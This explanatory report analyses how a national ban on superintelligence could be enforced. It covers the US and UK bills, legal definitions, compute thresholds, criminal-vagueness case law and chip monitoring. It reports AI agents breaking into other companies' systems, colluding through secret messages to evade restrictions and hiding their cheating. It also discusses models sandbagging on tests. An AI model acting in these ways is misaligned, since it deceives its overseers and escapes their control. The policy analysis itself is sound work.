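# How a National Ban on Developing Superintelligence Could Be Enforced

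## What a national ban is, and which ones have been proposed

A national ban on superintelligence is a law that makes it an offense in one country to build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains. Legislators in the United States and the United Kingdom proposed such bans in September 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar sponsor the US bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel presented the UK bill, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. A third proposal, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a year earlier, would have the US government test advanced systems without forbidding anyone to build them. None of the three had become law by early December 2026.

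Such a ban applies to development in the laboratory, before there is a product, a customer or a victim, whereas most law on AI applies later. In Britain, existing regulators usually deal with most AI systems "at the point of use", according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a written question in the House of Lords and the government's answer (Goldsmith and Wood, 2026). For example, a medical regulator looks at a diagnostic tool, and a financial regulator looks at a trading program. A ban also differs from a pause, which ends once some condition holds, and from a treaty, which binds governments and leaves each of them to bind its own companies. Even a worldwide treaty against superintelligence would therefore need something like these bills in every country that signed it.

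People define "superintelligence" differently. The term ordinarily refers to a theoretical AI that surpasses even artificial general intelligence (AGI), the level at which a machine would equal human reasoning, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A chess program that beats the world champion does not qualify, because it can only play chess. Sanders, quoted in Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), describes superintelligence as a mind "smarter than any human, capable of operating independently beyond our control". His description combines great ability with freedom from human control, and the bills weight these two differently, which matters because a system might have one without the other.

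### How a model is made, and why computing power shows

A modern AI model is a file of numbers, called parameters or weights, together with a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Making one takes specialized chips, data, and algorithms, which specify the calculations to perform. The parameters start out random. During training, the chips run text or other data through the model, compare its prediction of what comes next with what actually came next, and adjust every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After trillions of predictions, the model can write, program and reason to some degree. Because no engineer wrote those abilities into the model, its developers cannot be sure beforehand what it will be able to do. This creates a problem for any law that depends on what a model can do.

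In the next stage, post-training, developers train the model further on narrower material and by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, people or software score the attempts, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Post-training turns a predictor of text into an assistant, or into an agent that works for hours on its own. A model's abilities can therefore change a good deal after the first and usually longest stage of training. Inference is running a trained model to answer a question or do a task, which does not change its parameters.

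The amounts of arithmetic involved are very unequal. Engineers estimate training compute, the total number of operations that go into training a model, at about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of data thus needs

6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations,

a little under the 10^25 at which the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill would begin. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, manages perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in work of this kind. One such chip would take about 800 years to reach 10^25. Ten thousand of them would take a month, and would draw something like 15 megawatts the whole time, enough for more than ten thousand American homes. Inference costs only about two operations per parameter per token, so a thousand-token answer from the same model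 amounts to half a second's work for one chip.

This is why nearly every enforcement proposal begins with computing power. Data can be copied in secret, and an algorithm may be an idea in a researcher's head, but ten thousand chips are easier to trace because someone has to make, buy, house and power them. The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which the campaign group ControlAI drafted for the British proposal, applies the same reasoning. It requires the resources the state monitors to be "measurable by reference to quantity, capacity or throughput", and compute is the only one that ministers would have to list from the start.

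The British draft and the American threshold define compute differently, though. The British draft means capacity, the chips a person has available, while the American threshold counts the operations that went into one model. An inspector can count the chips in a building, but to know how many operations went into a model, the inspector needs the company's records or some way to check how it used the chips. Neither number measures intelligence, and better algorithms keep getting more ability from the same number of operations. The version of Hawley's bill in US Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would require the energy secretary to propose rules that account for "ongoing improvements in algorithmic efficiency".

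### The Sanders–Casar bill

Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced their bill on September 3, 2026, and unveiled it on September 23. Axios noted that the announcement came the day OpenAI released Astra, a model that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said could be powerful enough to count as AGI.

Sanders and Casar's case for the bill starts from what AI companies admitted over the summer. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Bernie Sanders's Senate office recalled that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all acknowledged break-ins by their AI into other companies' systems. At OpenAI, more than 1,000 agents had exchanged secret messages and worked together to get around the company's restrictions, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover it. The office also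 quoted earlier promises from the three companies to halt or pause development if it outran their safeguards, and complained that none had taken meaningful steps to keep them. By this account, the bill only makes compulsory what the companies had already promised. The incidents are good evidence that developers can lose track of their current agents, but they support the pause more directly than the permanent ban, which rests on a further claim about systems that nobody has yet been able to test.

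The bill would permanently ban building or deploying superintelligence and pause "advanced AI", which covers systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, according to Stan (2026) in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. The pause would begin at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, and would have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before public release, Roll Call reported. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements and using export controls against superintelligence abroad. Casar told reporters that the bill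 would not pause all AI, and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs.

The proposal's prospects are poor. It did not yet have a bill number when it was unveiled, and the Associated Press, in a story carried as ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026), considered it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. If it is not enacted before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse, and the sponsors would have to introduce it again.

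### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 faces the same deadline. Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced it on September 29, 2025 with Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and it went to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The bill would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy within 90 days of becoming law. Developers of advanced AI would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights. Nobody could deploy an advanced system without complying.

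Developers who complied could still go on to build more capable systems. The bill is meant to give Congress evidence. Within 360 days, the energy secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight, including proposals for continuous monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing. The program would also have to develop options for "preventing or managing" superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, including nationalization. It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. A Republican senator had therefore put the idea of stopping superintelligence into a bill a year before Sanders did, but his bill left that decision to Congress after the tests.

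### The British bill

ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against what it regards as a risk of human extinction, wrote the British proposal with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The draft aims to prevent the development of superintelligence in the United Kingdom, to monitor and restrict its precursors (resources, abilities and lines of research that could lead to it), and to make the government work toward an international prohibition. It would create new criminal offenses, punishable by imprisonment or large fines.

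Sobel, who sits for Leeds Central and Headingley, introduced the bill on September 8, 2026. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists it for that day as a Ten Minute Rule motion, which lets a backbencher make a short speech for a new law. The procedure is better suited to drawing attention to a subject than to legislating. Parallel Parliament, a site that follows bills, warns that a proposal at this stage may consist of only a title and a one-sentence summary, and that usually only bills drawn in the annual ballot get priority for a second reading, the first real debate. ControlAI's draft is the best guide to what the sponsors want, but it was written before September 8 and its wording may not be final.

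Parliament was to hold the second reading of Sobel's bill on November 13, according to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. But UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) listed 22 private members' bills for that day, and Sobel's was not among them. The law firm Pinsent Masons had warned in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* that bills of this type very rarely become law because they lack parliamentary time and government support.

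The subject continued to come up in Parliament, though not as part of the passage of Sobel's bill. On November 18, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report on AI safety. It identifies gaps in British law, including the lack of statutory powers to get access to models, controls on training, and a "power to stop". The next day, Davies (2026) reported in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* that Lake, an MP for the Welsh party Plaid Cymru, would call on the government to restrict "runaway machine intelligence" and introduce binding rules for the most powerful systems.

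### Who wants a ban, and who does not

Sobel argues from national security and says little about economics. In the speech that Pinsent Masons quoted, he told the Commons that a superintelligence inside British borders would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres, under no one's command". On September 11 more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to back the bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to pursue an international agreement. The signatories came from several parties and included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, Robin Butler. Sobel has also written of a coalition of over 125 parliamentarians, but they support ControlAI's call for binding regulation of the most powerful AI, which an MP can want without wanting a ban.

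In the United States, some support for a ban comes from inside the AI industry. ABC News carried statements from two employees of AI companies. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that nobody should be playing such games. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was not speaking for his employer, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current course. Their statements show that a ban has backers among people who know the work firsthand, but not how common that view is at these companies.

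The British government refused to support the bill on the day Sobel presented it. Ministers said a ban was not the "right approach", though *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that they were exploring narrower measures against risks to national security. The reasons can be found in *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a statement made the day before by the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan. He acknowledged that agents had acted beyond what their operators intended, including in an incident at the government's own AI Security Institute. But he also wanted Britain to be a country that "develops, deploys, and benefits from the most advanced AI", and a ban on developing superintelligence would be hard to reconcile with that aim.

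The government has since softened its language. In a letter of September 23 to Liam Byrne, the chair of the business committee, Narayan (2026) promised to keep "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) records an exchange on November 30 in which Burnham told MPs to treat the day as the start of "a new conversation about AI". He read out a letter in which staff at the AI Security Institute said that AI companies now use AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. These statements don't amount to support for Sobel's bill, but they suggest that in September the government was rejecting this bill more than any legal limit on development.

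At the United Nations, in the week that Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill, President Trump repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI and described its development as a race with China: "whoever wins superintelligence wins". He and Sobel agree that superintelligence would bring decisive power, but they disagree about who would hold it. Trump's argument works only if the country that builds the system also controls it, and Sobel argues that no one would. If Sobel is right, the United States would gain nothing by building it before China, but if he is wrong, a country that bans superintelligence gives up the most valuable technology there is to rivals that don't ban it. No experiment has settled the question, and the worrying incidents with today's agents don't settle it either, because people managed to shut those systems down.

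Some people who share the sponsors' fears have not backed the ban. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that Sanders and Casar "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously" but that "a more measured approach is necessary to get this right". Three weeks earlier, he had called for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and President Xi Jinping of China. Casar said that others, including people in the tech industry, had resisted a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement because they thought other countries would not pause. He responded that no other industry gets to set its own tolerance for risk.

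### What enforcement requires

Whether a ban can be enforced is a separate question from whether it is wise. Enforcement requires a defined offense, a way to detect it, a penalty, and authority over everyone able to commit it. Drunk-driving law is an unusually clear example of all four. Legislators set a blood-alcohol limit, roadside devices measure drivers' alcohol levels, courts take away offenders' licenses, and police can stop any driver on the road. The limit is only a proxy for dangerous driving, but it is a close one, and drivers know what it is.

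Each part is harder with superintelligence. The law has to define the offense clearly enough for an engineer to know in advance whether a project is lawful, even though nobody has built a superintelligence. No simple test detects a violation, so investigators would have to rely on chips, electricity use, research records and tests of finished models, most of which look much the same in a lawful project. The penalty has to deter people who may expect vast wealth or a strategic advantage. If the sponsors are right about the danger, punishing someone who has already succeeded would do very little good, so the penalty has to apply to earlier steps.

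Strength in one part does not make up for a gap in another. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would let officials examine advanced models closely but would not make building one a crime, and a life sentence deters few people who do not expect to be caught. Authority may be the easiest of the four to overlook, because public debate focuses almost entirely on a few large companies. Universities, foreign firms that rent American or British data centers, and the armed forces and intelligence services may also become able to build superintelligence. An American ban that covered only private companies would not stop the Pentagon from building it.

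## Defining what is forbidden

Developers can obey a ban on superintelligence only if they know what it forbids, as drivers know the legal alcohol limit. Legislators can base the ban on any of four criteria: a level of ability, the power to do a certain kind of harm, the use of more than a certain amount of training compute, or particular traits that could lead to superintelligence. The Sanders–Casar bill uses all four, though its compute threshold determines which systems it would pause and then license, not which it would ban permanently. The British draft uses harm and precursor traits, and would have ministers monitor computing power without setting a limit. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill does not ban building any system, but it uses compute to identify the developers who must submit to testing.

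### Ability compared with a human's

The definition of superintelligence in the Sanders–Casar bill narrowed during September. Sanders and Casar's September 3 summary defined it as a system whose capabilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks". Under the text they introduced on September 23, now numbered S. 5493, a system has to beat human performance in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026). The Associated Press, which received the bill before other outlets, also reported "exceeds" in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), as did Roll Call. The summary's "match" may just have been loose drafting, since Sanders's office described the target that same day as systems that "surpass human intelligence", in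 a statement quoted in Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*.

The difference between the two wordings decides whether the permanent ban covers artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches human reasoning without exceeding it. Under the September 3 wording, OpenAI's Astra, which the company's president thought might count as AGI, could have been illegal on the day of its release. Under the later wording, Astra would be lawful until it outperformed people in more than half of whatever the law counts as a domain. "Most" also sets a higher threshold than "a broad range", since twenty fields out of a hundred would be a fairly broad range.

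Neither version specifies which humans the machine must outperform. Drafting contracts better than the average adult is a low bar, because the average adult cannot draft one. Outperforming a good solicitor is harder, and outperforming a firm of solicitors is harder still. The law also needs a way to count domains. A model that excels at mathematics has one domain toward a majority if mathematics counts as a single domain, but three if algebra, topology and number theory count separately. Legislators could fix both problems with a schedule that names the domains, the tests and the people whose scores set the bar. They would then have to keep replacing the tests, because developers train models on material that resembles them.

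The Hawley–Blumenthal bill keeps "match or exceed" but adds two conditions. A system must also be able to work autonomously for long stretches in open-ended settings, and must have the potential to modify itself in ways that get around human control. It qualifies as superintelligence if it meets all three conditions or could easily be modified to meet them. This comes closer to what Sanders says he fears, a mind that is both very capable and beyond control. The definition's imprecision does little harm in that bill, because it is used only to decide what officials study, and nobody goes to prison for building a system that meets it.

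### The harm a system could do

ControlAI's British draft defines a superintelligence as an AI system that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it has the capabilities to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the authorities that protect the country. The draft lists these as the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The definition is based on the danger the ban is meant to prevent, not on how intelligent the system is, so a prosecutor would not have to compare the system with a person.

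The draft's definition also covers systems that few people would call superintelligent. An agent that is excellent at breaking into computer networks and mediocre at everything else would arguably meet it if the agent could shut down police communications across the country for a week. The draft's term "AI system" would not exclude this agent, because it covers any system that adapts its behavior in ways its developers did not fully specify. The definition also does not require a system to act on its own initiative, so the agent would count even if it did this damage only when a criminal told it to. However, a machine far beyond human ability in every science would be lawful if it had no means of overpowering the state.

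The draft does not specify which circumstances a court should assume when deciding what a model "can" do. A model that cannot disable anything on an isolated computer might be able to with an internet connection and a bank account. If the court assumes the model's actual circumstances, a developer could comply by keeping it isolated, even though the law is meant to ban development. If the court assumes the worst circumstances, the ban would cover many more systems.

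Sobel and ControlAI also proposed a shorter definition of superintelligence, in an amendment to a separate cybersecurity bill. The amendment, described in ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* and supported by more than ten MPs, would let a minister order data centers to shut down in an emergency. Its definition covers a system that can "autonomously compromise national security", escape human oversight and "upend international stability". "Autonomously" excludes the criminal's hacking tool, and "and" means a system must have all three abilities. But "upend international stability" would give a jury very little guidance. The wording suits an emergency power better than a crime, since a minister in an emergency has to act on suspicion anyway.

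The Sanders–Casar bill also has a harm test, and a system is illegal if it meets either that test or the ability test. According to Cappelletti, a system meets the harm test in the introduced version if it could plan and carry out "the destruction or disempowerment of humanity". That is a much higher bar than the British test, which requires only damage to a single state. The September 3 summary gave "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government" as an example of disempowering humanity, and "undermining" could cover much ordinary political misconduct.

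No laboratory can test either kind of harm directly. Evaluators can let a model attack a sealed network or measure how well it persuades volunteers, but they then have to guess from those results what the whole system would do against a real army or police force. Two experts could make opposite guesses from the same results and give conflicting testimony at trial.

### Compute thresholds

A compute threshold avoids most of this argument, because a developer can work out the number before training begins, at about six operations per parameter for each training token. The six comes from the arithmetic of training. To make a prediction from one token, the chips do roughly one multiplication and one addition for every parameter. To work out how each parameter should change, they do about twice as much again, which brings the total to six operations. A model with 200 billion parameters and 20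 trillion tokens of training data therefore takes

6 × 2 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13 = 2.4 × 10^25 operations.

That is more than twice the Sanders–Casar line and about a quarter of the 10^26 that some other laws use. Only the parameters a model uses for each token count toward the total. Many recent models contain separate groups of parameters and send each token through only a few of them. A model with a trillion parameters that used 50 billion for each token would need only 6 × 10^24 operations for the same data, and would fall below both lines despite being five times the size.

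| Law or bill | Training compute | What applies at that level |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar bill | 10^25 or more | A pause, then a federal charter and approval before release |
| EU AI Act | Above 10^25 | A presumption of "systemic risk", with duties to notify, evaluate and secure the model |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Above 10^26 | Compulsory federal testing |
| California's SB 53 | Above 10^26 | Transparency reports and incident reporting, with published safety frameworks from the largest developers |

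None of these thresholds defines superintelligence. Crossing the European one does not settle whether a model is risky, since a provider can try to persuade the European Commission that its model is an exception. Misclassifying a model has much less serious consequences there than under the Sanders–Casar bill, which would make it a crime to cross the threshold during the pause. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train. A pause at 10^25 would therefore forbid companies from training the kind of model that the public has used for years without disaster.

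A line at 10^26 operations would catch too little. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than that to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A law that relied on this line alone would have missed them. The lower line is more likely to catch such models, though any fixed line will miss more of them as algorithms improve. Kaplan added that public estimates of the company's training compute had typically been too high, which suggests that an enforcer would need the developer's own records.

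Legislators also have to decide which operations count. California counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original training run. A model that took 9 × 10^24 operations in its first stage and 2 × 10^24 in post-training would exceed the Sanders–Casar threshold if the law counted both stages, but not if it counted only the first. The same question arises for operations spent on failed experiments or on running one model to write training data for another. If the law sets a precise threshold but doesn't specify what counts toward it, two honest companies could calculate different totals for the same work.

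OpenAI's leaders have suggested measuring the finished model's perplexity, a score for how well it predicts text, instead of training compute. Kaplan objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. So far, there is no agreed measure that tracks ability more closely than compute does and that developers could not manipulate.

### Precursor traits

The Sanders–Casar bill would apply before superintelligence exists. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a libertarian magazine's article on the introduced text, the bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and it lists six. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of them, and deployment includes use inside the company that made it. The first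 is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is getting around restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call also lists the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. Stan, working from the sponsors' section-by-section summary, calls self-modification a warning sign to watch for, which sounds milder, but Casar described a ban on systems with these traits when he presented the bill.

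Reason objects that the ban would cover AI already in use. The best evidence for this comes from the ban's sponsors, who claimed in their own press release that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are among the six traits, any one of which is enough to bring a system under the ban.

A defender of the bill could reply that "automate" means automate completely, but the offense depends on the words "automate or greatly accelerate", so a prosecutor would not need to show that humans had left the process. The *Technical primer* that Britain's AI Security Institute published on November 30, 2026 does separate the two, using "AI R&D automation" for the growing delegation of research work to AI and "recursive self-improvement" for full automation, with no need for human intervention. The bill uses the second term only once and never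 defines it. Present systems have reached AI R&D automation in this sense, but not recursive self-improvement. According to *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Anthropic reported that by August 2026 its systems were completing 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier.

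"Greatly" is no easier to apply. Anthropic's safety policy offers an example of how it might be made more exact. According to Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI as the plausible cause. Even with a number, people disagreed about whether the company had reached the threshold. Early in November, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" it. Cotra, who works at the independent evaluator METR, read her colleagues' investigation of the company and concluded that it already had. On November 10, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, but it based this on what it expected from future models. A company can use such a forecast to decide when to take more care, but a criminal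 court would want to know whether the acceleration had already happened.

A bill in Congress, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would direct federal scientists to track how far AI is improving itself, according to the office of Rep. Whitesides, one of its sponsors. If their work produced a trusted figure for how much AI speeds up its own development, a later ban could use that figure instead of the word "greatly".

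The British draft splits precursors into three groups. "Resources" are measurable inputs such as compute. "Skills" are abilities that suggest a system is getting close to superintelligence, and ministers would have to list four: attacking computer systems, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring financial resources, and developing dangerous technology. "Accelerants" are research goals that would make superintelligence much more likely, and the draft names automated AI research as one. Intentionally working on an accelerant would be a crime in itself. Work "designed to produce a material improvement" in one of the four skills would also be a crime, because the draft counts it as helping to develop superintelligence.

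A bank might improve an automated trading program that adapts its behavior, handles assets without anyone directing each trade, and earns enough to pay for staff and services. On a literal reading, the bank would be deliberately improving what ControlAI calls "financial resource acquisition capability". Its lawyers would answer that a skill counts only if getting better at it is "reasonably regarded as indicative of proximity" to superintelligence, and that trading profits don't indicate this. They would probably win, but the bank would already have been charged with the draft's most serious offense, and the draft rules out the defense that the work was meant to do good.

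The British draft treats automated research more carefully than the American bill does. It covers only AI that acts with "material autonomy", meaning that the AI shapes the aims or methods of the research and no person has specified or approved them before each important stage. AISI reports that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, so much of today's AI-assisted research would probably fall outside the definition. It is less clear whether the definition covers the quarter of Anthropic's work that runs with only high-level supervision. The clause that defines material autonomy also contains a drafting error, since it refers to itself instead of the clause before it.

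### Four hard cases

Leading models are now brilliant at some things and poor at others. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Anthropic's Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. The same month, Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met the standard it expects of its employees on any task drawn from its own work. Such a model is better at mathematics than nearly every living mathematician, but it is not obviously better than people in most domains, so it probably falls outside the ability test. Its mathematics would not bring it under the harm test either, because proving theorems does not threaten the police. A compute test might or might not cover it. The American precursor list very likely would, because a model this good at mathematics and programming is also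 useful for AI research. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, possessing such a model could be a crime even if it fell well short of superintelligence.

A model might also hide its abilities by deliberately doing badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. It might do this because its training has taught it that high scores lead to restrictions. There is some reason to worry, because Axios reported that the OpenAI agents that broke into another company's systems in the summer of 2026 tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' rules. The word "exhibits" in the September 3 summary fits this case badly, since a model that hides an ability does not exhibit it. The British wording, "can cause," is better because it covers abilities that nobody has seen yet, though a prosecutor still has to prove they exist. Deceiving humans is on the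 American list of precursors, so a model caught sandbagging would be illegal for that alone. Only a compute threshold applies regardless of how the model behaves, which is a good reason to keep one in the law even though it measures ability poorly.

Other systems become dangerous only after someone changes them. A developer may train a model to refuse requests for help with weapons, and a stranger with the weights may train the refusals away for very little money. The September 3 summary dealt with this by including systems that "can easily be modified" to reach the forbidden level. That puts the duty on the original developer, who is the easiest person to find, but it leaves "easily" undefined. A statute could set a limit, for example by covering any ability that a skilled team could bring out with 1% of the original training compute. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill also covers the person who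 makes the change, because it counts anyone who "substantially modifies" an advanced system as a developer. A compute threshold helps least with modified systems, because a small change adds almost nothing to the total compute.

Teams of AI copies are the most awkward case to define. Ten thousand copies of one model, each about as able as a good engineer, could divide up a project, check one another's work and finish in days what a company would need years to do. No single copy would exceed human performance, but the team might outperform any group of people ever assembled. GovAI makes a similar point about research, where only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI and copies could add the equivalent of millions more. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill defines an AI system as "a particular model, program, or tool", which seems to mean judging each model by itself. The British definition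 depends only on what "a system" can do, and a court could treat the whole team as one system. Training compute is the same however many copies run, since making copies takes no further training. A law meant to cover teams would have to define the system as the model together with the tools, the permissions and the number of copies that someone runs at once, so the same model could be lawful on one computer and illegal in a large data center.

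### Whether the words are clear enough for a crime

A rule that leads to an inspection can be somewhat vague, but American courts tolerate much less vagueness in a criminal law. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a criminal law violates the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process if it is "so vague that it fails to give ordinary people fair notice" of what it punishes, or if it invites arbitrary enforcement. The case concerned a law that lengthened prison sentences for people with three earlier convictions for violent felonies. One clause counted as a violent felony any crime that involved a "serious potential risk of physical injury to another". Judges had to imagine the ordinary version of a crime, estimate how risky it was, and decide how much risk was enough, with no guidance on any of these steps. The Court struck down the clause after trying for nearly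 a decade to make it work.

The words "could lead to" superintelligence have much the same weakness. A judge would have to imagine how a technology might develop and estimate the chance that it ends in something nobody has built, without being told what chance is too high. Almost any advance in AI could lead to superintelligence. The six listed traits are easier to defend because each describes something a system does now. *Johnson* did not disturb the many laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what a defendant actually did. If a court read the definition as covering unlisted traits, it could strike out the open-ended part and keep the six.

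One reply to the vagueness objection is that Congress need not supply every detail. *Touby v. United States* (1991) concerned a law that let the attorney general ban a new drug temporarily, without waiting for the usual procedure, when necessary to avoid "an imminent hazard to the public safety". The defendants had made a stimulant called Euphoria, which was illegal only because officials had used that power. They argued that only Congress can create crimes. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law because Congress had told the attorney general what to consider, including the pattern of abuse and the risk to public health, and had put a time limit on each order.

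Congress could let the new Department of Artificial Intelligence do the same. The statute would set out the danger and the factors to weigh, and the department would publish a list of tests with a forbidden score on each, so that engineers would know what was prohibited. These tests would be less reliable than those for drugs, because a model's score depends on who runs the test, with what tools and for how long, whereas any chemist can identify Euphoria in an afternoon and get the same answer. In *Touby*, the Court also left open whether Congress must give more specific guidance when an agency's rules create crimes, and several of the present justices want tighter limits on delegation. But the Court kept its permissive general test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), so a carefully drafted delegation would probably survive.

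Drug law offers a second way to deal with developers who stay just outside whatever the department has listed. Since 1986, American law has treated a drug "analogue" intended for human consumption as if it were banned. Broadly, an analogue has a chemical structure substantially similar to that of a banned drug, and it either has a similar effect or is presented by the seller as having one. *McFadden v. United States* (2015) involved a man who sold "bath salts" as a legal substitute for cocaine. The Court held that prosecutors must prove the defendant knew either that the law controlled the substance or that it had the features that make it an analogue. The justices added that such a requirement eases worries about vagueness, because it protects people who break the law without realizing it.

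An AI version of the drug-analogue law would forbid systems substantially similar to one that the department had already banned. It would work well against a developer who renames a forbidden model or retrains it slightly, but it would do little about the first superintelligence, because there would be no banned original to compare it with. Prosecutors would also have to prove less under the bills than under *McFadden*. According to Reason, the criminal penalties in the Sanders–Casar bill cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, and recklessness in American criminal law usually means ignoring a risk that one knows about. The British draft defines recklessness more broadly, to include developers who failed to give a substantial risk "due consideration" when a reasonable person with the same expertise would have behaved differently. It also presumes that the risk was substantial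 whenever the work has materially improved one of the four listed skills. Defendants need a stricter test of knowledge when the definition of what is forbidden is vaguer, but both proposals combine a vague definition with a loose test.

British courts could not strike the law down as an American court could. They can declare an Act of Parliament incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights, which requires crimes to be reasonably clear, but the Act stays in force until Parliament changes it. Parliament has banned things by their effects before. The Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 makes it an offense to supply almost any substance that affects a person's mental state by acting on the nervous system, but exempts alcohol, caffeine, medicines and some others. The superintelligence draft would leave a similar amount to regulations. Ministers would prescribe the precautions developers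 must take, and would have to explain to Parliament which dangers each one addresses and review that explanation at least every six months. They could also set test thresholds, but only as evidence that a skill had improved, so a developer who stayed under every threshold could still face prosecution.

Rules of this kind take time to write, and the American department that would write them does not exist yet. Until it had staff and a list of tests, developers would have only the statute's text to follow. The 10^25 threshold is the only part of the Sanders–Casar bill that an engineer could apply on the day it became law, although it is also the part least related to intelligence.

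## Monitoring chips, data centers and cloud services

A developer can calculate in advance whether a training run will exceed 10^25 operations, but it is harder for the state to find runs that developers want to hide. It can look for the chips, for the customers who rent them, or for signs of training in how the chips are operating. Most proposals combine these methods because each would miss some runs.

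*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the most detailed scheme, a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group in Berkeley that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with methods like today's. Every country that joined would have to apply the chip rules at home, so those rules can also serve as a draft of domestic law. A national enforcer would find the job easier than the treaty's inspectors would, since it could order companies to hand over their records and would usually be dealing with a business instead of a foreign government.

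### How much hardware a forbidden run needs

In training, an H100 averages about 40% of its rated speed of 10^15 operations a second, because it spends much of its time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. One chip therefore performs

10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10^19 operations a day,

and 10^25 operations take about 290,000 chip-days, for example 2,900 chips running for 100 days. MIRI's draft puts the 2025 price of 16 H100s at around $500,000, so 2,900 of them would have cost some $90 million. Few universities could find that much, but a large bank could.

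The table repeats the calculation for other cluster sizes. Its last column, which is based on Scher and colleagues' judgment, shows how easily authorities could find a cluster of each size.

| H100-class chips | Time to 10^24 operations | Time to 10^25 operations | Finding the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | Easy |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | Unclear |
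| 100 | 9.5 months | 8 years | Quite difficult below this size |
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | Challenging |

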